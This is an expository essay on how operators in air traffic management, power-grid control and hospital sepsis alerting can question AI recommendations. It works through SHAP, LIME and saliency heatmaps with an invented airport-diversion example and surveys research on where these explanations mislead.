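# Visual Tools for Questioning AI Recommendations in Safety-Critical Work

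## What does an operator need to know before accepting an AI recommendation?

In many kinds of safety-critical work, software now suggests what to do next, such as a new route for an aircraft, a way to reconnect a substation or a check on a patient. A recommendation here is the action or option an AI system proposes for a person to accept, change or reject. The operator is the person who makes that decision and is responsible for the result, such as a pilot, controller, grid engineer or doctor.

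Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reproduce a ten-step scale of automation, from no help at all to a computer that ignores the human. At step 3 the computer narrows the choice to a few options, at step 4 it suggests one, and at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. Most of the systems discussed here fall around these three steps. Many designers went straight to step 4, and Ziadeh and Knoche complain that researchers studying these systems never asked whether users wanted a finished recommendation.

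A model computes its output from features, which are inputs such as wind speed or a patient's blood pressure. Designers often add a chart showing which features affected the output. Visual analytics goes further by linking interactive charts to computation, so a person can filter, compare and test instead of only reading. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) describes the purpose of visual analytics as supporting analytical reasoning.

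### Three workplaces

On September 21, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of a planning tool called SMART around Washington, D.C. Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) reports that it covered all 22 of the country's en route centres by November 12. The software compares airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, predicts where traffic will become congested, and recommends routes and departure times, according to the agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. The recommendations go to traffic managers, who oversee the overall flow of traffic. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of the company that builds SMART said of these managers, "they are the decider, they are the judge." Controllers still keep individual aircraft apart.

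Traffic managers have a fair amount of time to consider a recommendation. In AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, the US transportation secretary described a small change of flight path proposed an hour and a half to two hours before a conflict, and the FAA also wants to plan days and weeks ahead. An error mostly causes delays and wastes fuel. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* states that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Still, a bad forecast can disrupt many flights at once. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* describes a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for one Washington airport to divert. The FAA's chief said SMART could have helped in this case, but a planner who accepted a route based on an equally outdated forecast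 would face the same disruption.

Air traffic controllers who separate aircraft work on a much shorter timescale. The *Final Project Report* of a project on conflict-detection tools gives the tools' look-ahead time as typically 5 to 10 minutes. Recommendations in this field are partly still at the planning stage. At EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, the aids described in the *ARGOS Factsheet* only detect conflicts, while the system meant to replace them would also propose the best solutions.

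The power-grid case comes from TenneT, the Dutch high-voltage grid operator. When too much power flows through a line, engineers can often relieve it by reconnecting the substations around it, which costs far less than paying power stations to change their output. There are a great many ways to do this. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes software that searches them for one part of the network with nine controllable substations and offers control-room operators a set of switching plans for the next day. Fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. The operators do this work the evening before and can wait about an hour for an answer.

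Closer to real time, the operator no longer has an hour to decide. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will overheat and disconnect itself in 15 minutes and the remedy takes 10, the operator has 5 minutes to choose. A wrong choice can do great harm. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that congestion can set off a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. GridOptions is unusual in having reached a control room. NESO, Britain's system operator, found that tools of this kind remain confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

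Sepsis alerts are a common example in hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and international guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour when it is likely, or within three hours when it is only possible and the patient is not in shock. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals, computes a risk score from the patient's record. When the score crosses a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert and must decide whether to examine and treat the patient. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of the model on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the threshold examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it flagged 18% of all stays. A clinician who assumed that no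 alert meant no sepsis could lose a patient, while acting on every alert would mean treating many people for an illness they did not have. Clinicians also make serious mistakes without AI. Chatzimparmpas cites an estimate that misdiagnosis of severe illness kills or permanently disables around 795,000 Americans a year.

### An invented example: three airports

Real systems are too large to explain in full here, so we use a small invented one throughout. A flight has to divert, and an AI system ranks three airports. It scores each airport from 0 to 1 on four criteria, called the model's features, where higher is better. It then multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

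| | Weather | Runway | Flight time | Medical care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| **Airport A** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| **Airport B** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| **Airport C** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

The system recommends B. The captain is the operator, and has to decide whether to go there.

### The operator's questions

The captain might reasonably ask at least five questions. Most are partly about the model, which a person could check by inspecting the software alone, and partly about the world, which requires someone to look outside.

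An operator may ask why the system recommended B and not A. This is mainly a question about the model, and the answer is in its scores and weights. People usually want to compare the recommendation with a specific alternative, often what they would have done anyway. The main table in GridOptions allows this by listing the plans in rows, with the heaviest line loading and the number of substations to switch for each hour. One row is the plan operators prefer whenever it is feasible, which is to leave the substations in their normal state. A table like this cannot show whether the weights are right. Giving weather a weight of 0.4 and medical care 0.1 is somebody's judgement, and it may be a poor one if a flight is diverting because a passenger has had a heart attack.

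An operator also needs to know what would change the recommendation. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input for which the model would give a different output. Running the model can identify one, but not whether the change could really happen. Whether fog could form at B within the hour, for example, depends on the weather. The recommendation also depends as much on the preferences built into the system as on the data. Viebahn and colleagues note that if their method is set to consider only avoiding switching, it finds the plan with the least switching, which may not have the lowest line loading. The first version of their dashboard let operators sort and filter the proposed plans, but running new load calculations from the screen was left for future work. Evidence on how much counterfactuals help is mixed. Ziadeh and Knoche found some studies in which they raised trust and made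 people think longer about a recommendation, and others in which they only added mental effort.

An operator also needs to know what the model left out. This is mostly a question about the world, and I suspect explanations of the model help less with it than with any of the operator's other questions.

An operator can easily read a list of the features a model uses, but the list doesn't show what is missing. The airport model has no feature for fuel, night closures or whether the airport has stairs that fit the aircraft. The gaps in GridOptions are documented. Its first version weighed line loading and the amount of switching, but not voltage deviations, which were left for later. TenneT leaves the final choice to the operator partly because the operator may have information that was not available when the software ran.

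An operator needs to know how likely a recommendation is to be right. Two different numbers can seem to answer this. One is a confidence score, which the model produces. The other is a track record of how often similar recommendations have turned out right, which nobody can know without checking outcomes. B's total of 0.75 is neither of these, and it does not mean a 75% chance that B is the right airport. Operators often lack both numbers. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the things GridOptions still needs. MeriTalk reported that members of Congress asked how the FAA measures the reliability of SMART's routing recommendations, and that the agency's chief named no benchmarks when one of them pressed him for those that would show the tool was ready to expand.

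Last, an operator needs to know whether the current case resembles the ones the system's builders used. That requires a description of the old cases and a close look at the new one. A model card, a short document on a model's training data, known biases and intended use, describes the old cases in general terms but cannot describe the new one. TenneT first deployed GridOptions with a fixed shortlist of plans so that operators would not face a new, unfamiliar set every day. Its staff chose the shortlist by analysing past days and would update it perhaps once a month. But new solar parks are changing how power flows in the same area, so a shortlist that suited last year's days may not suit a very sunny day next spring.

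### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

Ziadeh and Knoche observe that research on explainable AI covers both explaining how a model works and giving evidence that supports a recommendation. The two are easy to confuse, and an operator who confuses them can make a bad decision.

An explanation of an output describes how the model got from its inputs to its answer. "B has the highest weighted total" is a complete and correct explanation of the airport recommendation. Justifying the decision to use B requires good reasons for going there: the runway is long enough, the weather will hold, and the hospital can take the patient. Suppose the weather score for B came from a report two hours old, and fog has since closed the airport. The explanation is still correct, but the decision is no longer justified.

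A captain who knows airport B, has just spoken to its tower and has checked the fuel can justify landing there without knowing how the software ranked it. Ziadeh and Knoche found that experts in a field rely less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall.

Mussi and colleagues also distinguish an explainer, which accounts for what a system did, from a transparent display, which shows the current state of affairs. The display has to be updated constantly when the situation is changing. An explainer can help investigators after an accident, but a captain deciding whether to accept a recommendation needs to know about current conditions, such as fog.

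### Trust, reliance and challenge

An operator can over-rely on an AI by accepting wrong advice or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. In an example of over-reliance from Mussi and colleagues, a power grid operator trusts the AI too much in an emergency and neglects a manual intervention that a congested line needs, and the failure spreads.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015) reports that air traffic controllers rejected advice in 25% of cases when it replayed their own earlier solutions but they believed it came from automation. They may have been prejudiced against the automation, or they may not solve the same conflict the same way twice, which is why the follow-up study set out to measure their consistency. Rejecting advice is under-reliance only if the advice was right for the situation.

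Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is, both in general and case by case. The case-by-case match is harder to achieve. If a system is right 90 times in 100, an operator who accepts 90 recommendations and rejects 10 at random has matched its general reliability, but on average still accepts 9 wrong recommendations and rejects 9 right ones. An operator who accepts all 100 makes fewer mistakes, accepting 10 wrong recommendations and rejecting no right ones. To do better than either, an operator has to be able to tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

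Challenging a recommendation means questioning it with evidence and, if warranted, changing or rejecting it. This includes checking advice and then accepting it, but not rejecting it on a hunch. A display can be popular without helping operators do this. It can also make people accept more advice, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Viebahn and colleagues, for example, write mainly about winning operators' trust and acceptance, and they involved operators throughout the design to achieve this.

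Leyli-abadi and colleagues make a stronger claim for the same tool. They class it as evaluative AI, meaning decision support that gives evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, and they write that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible because an operator who has to weigh several plans cannot just approve one without thinking. But they offer the claim as a reason for the design and don't test it in an experiment. A test would have to mix bad plans with good ones and count how many of the bad ones operators caught.

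## What do heatmaps and feature-importance bars show, and where do they mislead?

The usual way to explain an AI recommendation is with one of two plots. A feature-importance bar plot draws one bar for each feature, usually sorted by size. A saliency heatmap colours the parts of an image, table or text that most affected the model's output. Both display feature attributions, which measure how much each feature moved the output away from a chosen baseline, such as the model's average output.

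"Heatmap" can also mean a map of safe and unsafe actions, such as the headings an aircraft could take without a conflict. Unlike a saliency heatmap, which describes the model, this kind of map describes the external situation and doesn't depend on what the AI recommends.

### How SHAP splits up a score

Many bar plots come from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between a given output and the baseline. In Chromik's example from *Making SHAP Rap*, a model's predictions average 50% and one prediction is 75%, so SHAP divides the extra 25 percentage points among the features.

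The calculation starts with every feature hidden, when the best guess is the model's average output. SHAP then reveals the features one at a time and records how far each moves the output. The answer can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. For feature i, the attribution is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any group of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that group. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is how much feature i adds to that output. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the sum runs over every possible S.

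The bars always add up to the output minus the baseline. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have both this property and two other reasonable ones: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model makes it contribute more. The number of feature groups doubles with each added feature, so for models with many features the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

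When features interact, the effect SHAP calculates for each one depends on the order in which it adds them. Suppose the airport software also took 0.10 off the score of any airport with both bad weather and a short runway, and the baseline airport had neither. If SHAP adds the bad weather first, the score doesn't change, and adding the short runway then lowers it by 0.10. In the opposite order, the weather lowers it by 0.10. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each feature a bar of −0.05. Yet fixing either problem alone would restore the full 0.10, which a reader couldn't tell from the bars.

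### The bars for airport B

The actual airport model has no such interactions, so its bars are easy to work out by hand. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a weighted sum of independent features, each bar is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average value. If the baseline is the average of the three airports, B's weather score of 0.9 is 0.233 above the average of 0.667, so its weather bar is 0.4 × 0.233, or +0.093. The first row below gives all four of B's bars against this baseline, and the second gives them against a baseline of zero on every criterion.

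| Baseline | Weather | Runway | Flight time | Medical care | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of A, B and C** | +0.093 | −0.010 | −0.033 | +0.013 | +0.063 |
| **Zero on everything** | +0.360 | +0.210 | +0.100 | +0.080 | +0.750 |

The first row adds up to 0.063, which is B's total of 0.750 minus the average total of 0.687. It shows that B beats the average option mostly because of better weather, but not why B beats A, which is probably what the captain wants to know. A's runway scores 0.9 against B's 0.7, but B's runway bar is tiny because its score is close to the average of the three. Comparing B with A requires using A as the baseline instead of the average.

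Airport C also affects the bars, although no captain would choose it. If C's runway score fell from 0.6 to 0.2 while A, B and the weights stayed the same, the average runway score would drop to 0.6 and B's runway bar would change from −0.010 to +0.030.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common baselines: all zeros, the average case, real cases from the training data, or a specially made input, such as a blurred copy of an image. The bars for a patient's sepsis score would differ depending on whether the baseline was the average inpatient or a healthy adult. Either chart could be useful, but a clinician has to know which baseline it uses.

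### LIME and saliency heatmaps

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a model's output without looking inside the model. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, usually with a few features, and draws the fitted weights as bars. This assumes that the model behaves almost linearly for cases close to the original. Sometimes it doesn't, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing that to the user.

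For images, LIME first cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. *ExpLIMEable*, by Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues, demonstrates the method on brain scans. Their software blacks out random patches, runs the tumour classifier on each altered scan, and fits a linear model to the outputs. It then colours patches green if they supported the classification and red if they supported a different one.

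Gradient methods use the network's internal calculations to measure how fast the output changes when one pixel changes very slightly. The simplest saliency heatmap colours each pixel by this gradient. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of several noisy copies of the image to get a cleaner one. Integrated Gradients adds up each pixel's gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a completely black one, to the real image, then multiplies the total by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, so the heatmap could hide a dark area on an X-ray that a radiologist would care about.

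*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, where the network has condensed the picture into a coarse grid of detected patterns. The method measures how strongly each pattern raises the score for a chosen class, such as "pneumonia". It then adds up the patterns' maps, weighted by those strengths, and stretches the result over the image as a heatmap, which looks like a soft blob of colour. A blob over the left lung means that something there raised the score, but the clinician has to work out what it was.

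### Methods that disagree

The gradients of the airport model are its weights: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A version of LIME that varied the four scores slightly would give almost the same bars, all positive, with runway second largest. In the SHAP chart, the runway bar is negative and the smallest of the four. Both charts are correct, because the gradients measure how much B's total would change if a score changed, while SHAP measures how B differs from the average airport.

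Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% encountered conflicting model explanations in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the same research also compared six explanation methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

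Feature attributions depend on the model as well as the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same method, SHAP, to models that make the same predictions and reports that their attributions differ by model type. If a hospital replaced its risk model with an equally accurate one, the alerts could stay the same while the reasons shown to clinicians changed.

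Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct usually makes little sense, because each method makes its own assumptions, such as what baseline to use and what it means for a feature to be absent. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. The checklist would help a researcher, but a controller seems unlikely to read it during a shift.

Other researchers try to use the disagreement. *XALIGN* (2026) compares two versions of SHAP with LIME and treats agreement among them as a practical sign that an explanation is not a quirk of one technique. For example, the methods showed similar patterns for loan length and amount on a set of German credit records. A decision tool for fishing vessels also puts several methods side by side. Agreement is a fairly weak check, though, because all the methods can faithfully describe a model that has learned something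 false. *XALIGN* warns that agreement does not prove the pattern correct or causal.

*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between feature-importance methods to interactions and dependencies between features. It divides the data into regions where those effects are small, so the methods agree better within each region. The operator gets a more consistent chart but has to know which region the current case belongs to.

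### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple test of whether a heatmap that looks convincing because it highlights the right part of an image depends on the model at all. The researchers took a trained image network and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Once all the weights are random, nothing the network learned remains, so a heatmap that explains what it learned should change completely.

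Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when researchers scrambled parts of the network. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed practically the same however much of the network was scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its attributions became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but a person could still make out the shape of a bird in the heatmap after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

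Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until it had memorised them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. They point out that a heatmap of a CT scan cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis if it looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

*FedXCrop* (2026) repeated the first test on a crop-disease classifier, with similar results. It measured the correlation between heatmaps before and after randomisation for 40 pictures of apple leaves. For Grad-CAM, the correlation was 0.39 with only the final classifier randomised and 0.18 with the whole network randomised. For SmoothGrad, it was still 0.81 after the last block of layers was also randomised, and fell to about 0.3 only when earlier layers were randomised too. Yet SmoothGrad had been better at pointing to the diseased spots.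 Those spots have visible edges, so a method that mostly follows image structure can highlight them without revealing much about what the classifier learned.

LIME and a common version of SHAP have a similar problem with images. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that after randomising every weight in the model, their heatmaps still had a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals on a measure of local shape, although the ranking of the pixels changed a lot. The superpixels come from the image itself, so their outlines stay the same whatever the model does. How neatly a heatmap follows an organ therefore tells a clinician about the superpixels rather than the model.

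*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the task. When images contained two objects but only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that one and passed. A method that fails on ordinary photographs may therefore still be useful elsewhere. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) accordingly uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. Passing is also weak evidence, since a heatmap can depend on the model's weights and still mark the wrong places.

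Heatmaps also compare poorly with what experts mark. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a chest X-ray benchmark in which all seven methods tested, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists. Better models alone may not fix this, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports in its title.

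### Small changes, different charts

LIME and SHAP can give very different explanations for two nearly identical cases, which an operator would not expect. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) tested both methods on invented data with two features. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied a great deal between neighbouring points for a small neural network.

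LIME can give different explanations of the same case because it works from random samples. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tested LIME on text classifiers, changing only the number of samples. For film reviews, slight changes to that number produced very different explanations when it was below about 4,000. Using more samples helps but takes longer, which is a drawback for an operator with five minutes to decide.

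LIME's explanations also depend on its settings. Laguna and colleagues point out that a large superpixel can cover several regions with different meanings, which LIME then cannot distinguish. The colour used to replace a patch also affects the result. Their tool offers 36 ready-made explanations for each scan, where most displays show one, so that users can see how much the explanation varies with the settings.

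Retraining a model can also change its feature rankings. If two features carry almost the same information, one training run may rely more on the first and another on the second, with equally good predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of the features can then be both faithful to the single model and stable across retraining. Faithful rankings can flip up to 50% of the time, at which point the order of two such features is random. The paper includes a computer-checked proof and experiments on 11 datasets. If an operator sees "heart rate" ranked above "breathing rate" on Monday and below it after Tuesday's update, the change may therefore be noise.

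Error bars would show this. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops confidence intervals for one type of Shapley value, but they apply to a feature's importance across many cases, not to a single recommendation. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* argues that stability has to be measured for each combination of model and explanation method. If so, a supplier would have to retest an explanation method with every new model.

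### Features that move together

Features that vary together can make SHAP's bars misleading even when the model stays the same. SHAP has to hide features, but most models cannot run with missing values, so the software fills the gaps with values from other cases. Marginal SHAP chooses those values without regard to the features it has not hidden. It may then give an airport model an input that combines thick fog with perfect visibility. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method often creates such impossible combinations, which were absent from the model's training data, and that the model's outputs for them can distort the bars. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of widely used SHAP software use this method by default, and it is known to inflate the importance of correlated features.

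Conditional SHAP fills in the hidden features with values that fit the revealed ones, so fog comes with poor visibility. This avoids impossible cases but causes a different error. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that it can give credit to features the model never uses because they are correlated with features it does use. If the data contain m copies of the same information, each copy gets 1/m of the credit, including the one the model uses. Suppose the airport data held three identical weather readings and the model used just one. The weather bar of +0.093 would become three bars of +0.031, and weather would look slightly less important than flight time, whose bar is −0.033.

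Adding the three bars together would solve that problem. More generally, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions when some features are correlated, whereas attributions to groups of features can work. Grouping also suits operators, who tend to think about "the weather" rather than three sensors, but someone still has to choose the groups.

People may prefer a less realistic chart. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts compared several kinds of Shapley value and gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that treats every hidden feature as independent. That assumption makes impossible combinations of feature values more of a problem. Asking users which explanation they find clearest is therefore a poor way to choose one.

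### What a bar cannot tell about a change

Readers can easily make the mistake of taking a positive bar to mean "more of this raises the score" and a zero bar to mean "this makes no difference". Even in the simple airport model, B's runway bar is negative only because B's runway is below average, and a better runway would raise B's score. A captain who knew the average could work this out by dividing the bar of −0.010 by the gap of −0.033 to recover the runway's weight of 0.3.

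Even this correction fails with more complicated models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the paper proves that no rule for reading such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to changes in a feature near its current value.

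This is because these attributions depend on how the model behaves all the way out to the baseline, while the question is about cases close to the present one. Two models can give a patient exactly the same bar for blood pressure even if higher blood pressure raises the patient's risk score in one model and lowers it in the other.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the theorem's worst case also arises in practice, using eight standard datasets and ten neural networks for each. They changed features and checked whether the attributions had predicted how the networks would respond. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The problem therefore does affect trained networks, although it is less of a concern for an operator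 with a simple model and a small table of features.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that Shapley values, even when computed exactly, can rank a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction above one that matters. People do act on such values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

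Their remedy is to change the feature, run the model again and see whether the output changes. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an image classifier. The test would catch a real effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, provided the model's output does not change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features, but an operator checking one feature in one case may need only a few.

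### Misreading a correct chart

People also draw wrong conclusions from accurate charts. According to Chromik, Kaur and colleagues observed in 2020 that even experts misunderstood SHAP's plots, and that experienced machine-learning engineers often took them at face value. If people who build models misread these plots, nurses and controllers will probably need help with them.

Chromik tested a display that added written explanations to SHAP values for loan applications. Sixteen people explored it for 10 to 15 minutes, then predicted the model's output for six applicants. Six participants did worse than random guessing. One participant understood what the boxes on the chart meant but found it hard to apply them to the applicants.

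*Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes three gaps between an explanation chart and the insight a person takes from it. People may misread the chart, for instance by looking for a feature's value along an axis when the colour shows it. The chart may be the wrong kind for the question, or the conclusion may be too vague to check.

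Nuthalapati and colleagues give an example of an unsuitable chart for a model that predicts how fast diabetes will progress. A user looked at a scatter plot and concluded that blood pressure raised the prediction for most patients. The user had misjudged the numbers because so many dots overlapped, and a second chart that spread them out showed the opposite. The researchers built a prototype that turns a user's remark into a precise claim and draws a chart to test it. In a small online trial with 25 people, 84% called the extra charts very helpful. But when people had started with a wrong statement and missed the error, they spotted it after seeing the new charts only 56% of the time.

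People also commonly mistake a chart about the model for one about the patient. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions describe associations and can be read as causal only under assumptions that rarely hold. A long bar for blood pressure means that the model relied heavily on it for the prediction, but doesn't show whether lowering the patient's blood pressure would slow the disease.

Heatmaps are no easier to use. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 online participants 16 images each, with a heatmap made by Grad-CAM, LIME or a third method, and asked whether the AI had classified each image correctly. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance, but their average confidence was 73%. Most said they had some experience with explainable AI. Changing the colours did not affect their accuracy. Everyone saw heatmaps, so the results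 don't show whether having them was better or worse than having none. Labarta and colleagues say the artificial task, or heatmaps that did not match the model, may partly explain the low accuracy.

### What the plots are good for

The plots are still useful because they are familiar, take seconds to look at, and work with almost any model. They can also expose a large error in the data. If somebody typed B's weather score as 9.0 instead of 0.9, its weather bar would grow from +0.093 to about +2.25, and the captain would almost certainly notice. But an out-of-date score of 0.9 would give the same bar as a correct one.

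The best evidence for heatmaps concerns models that rely on an irrelevant cue. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME heatmaps. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the heatmaps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, though some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same pictures twice.

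In another experiment, explanations were a better guide than the usual accuracy score to which classifier would work on new data. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was right 94% of the time on test data, partly because it used words from the message headers, such as "Posting". On new web pages its accuracy fell to 57%. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the original test, at 89%, but higher on the new pages, at 69%. People with no expertise in machine learning mostly picked the better classifier once they saw which words each one used. Other volunteers improved the bad classifier by crossing out suspicious words, which took less than 11 minutes over three rounds.

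*Grad-CAM* similarly reports that its heatmaps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. In all these experiments, people were judging a model, usually from several examples and with no emergency under way. A hospital's technical staff do this before they switch a system on. An operator must instead judge a single recommendation, often from a model that is right most of the time.

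Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly linked to the outcome because of an accident in how the data was assembled. A bar plot would have listed the ID among the reasons for a prediction, and an engineer could then delete the field and run the model again. But a feature with a bar of zero can still affect the output, so an engineer who saw no bar for the ID could not be sure that the model ignored it.

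## What can an interactive display reveal about a single recommendation?

An interactive display lets the operator explore questions beyond the one the designer chose for a fixed bar plot. For example, the operator can change an input and rerun the model, or view the measurements behind a bar.

### Several explanations side by side

An operator can compare several explanation methods side by side to see whether they give the same reasons for a recommendation. In *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2026) describe a tool they built for this and tried on the movements of fishing vessels. Their model uses nine features, such as median speed and distance from the nearest port, to sort stretches of a vessel's track into four classes: moving forward, trawling, entering or leaving port, and anchoring. The model is a random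 forest, which combines the classifications of 100 decision trees, and its accuracy was 0.97.

Each path down a tree is an if-then rule. For example, one rule might be that if the vessel is fast and its track is nearly straight, it is moving forward. The researchers extracted the rules from all 100 trees and removed redundant and contradictory ones, which left 9,515. That is too many to read, so the tool counts them and draws the counts on top of a heatmap.

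The heatmap is a grid for one class, with a row for each feature and ten columns running from low to high values of that feature. Red cells mark values that push the model towards the class, blue cells mark values that push it away, and darker shades mean a stronger push. The square inside each cell is larger when more rules use those values to predict the class. The tool can show three grids side by side, one for each attribution method. Here the methods were LIME and two versions of SHAP. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees, and KernelSHAP estimates them by running the model on many inputs. Large squares appear in dark red cells where the rules and attributions agree, so a large square in a blue cell marks a contradiction between them.

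The methods mostly agreed. For example, all of them linked high speeds to forward movement. They disagreed about the curvature of the track. The researchers compute curvature by adding up the size of every change in the vessel's distance from its starting point, then dividing by the difference between the largest and smallest distance. A vessel recorded at 0, 2, 4 and 6 km has a curvature of 6/6, or 1, the value for nearly straight motion. One recorded at 0, 3, 1, 4 and 2 km has a curvature of 10/4, or 2.5.

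In TreeSHAP's explanation, low curvature counted against forward movement, whereas in those from KernelSHAP, LIME and the extracted rules it counted in favour. The majority result is more plausible, since a vessel under way usually travels in a fairly straight line. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also favour it, but suggest that TreeSHAP may have captured a complex interaction between features.

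Domain knowledge about how vessels move can't establish how this forest classifies them. If the forest does count a straight track as evidence against forward movement in some combinations of features, then TreeSHAP is right about the model, and the three sensible-looking explanations hide a flaw. A more direct check would be to increase the curvature of a straight track and run the forest again. The researchers propose giving less weight to an explanation method that keeps disagreeing with both experts and other methods. That could remove bad explanations, but also accurate explanations of a flawed model.

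*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, warns that operators often don't separate a model from its explanation, and advises developers to measure the accuracy of each separately. A controller who saw only the TreeSHAP grid might reject a correct classification because the explanation seemed strange.

The tool also still relies on heatmaps, so it has the weaknesses of the methods that produce the colours. Each grid summarises many tracks, so an operator using it for one vessel would have to find that vessel's value in every row. A large square there would mean only that many rules use such values, not that those rules decided this case. The evidence is a case study in which the researchers explored their own model. It shows that the display can expose a contradiction, but not that an operator would notice it or resolve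 it correctly.

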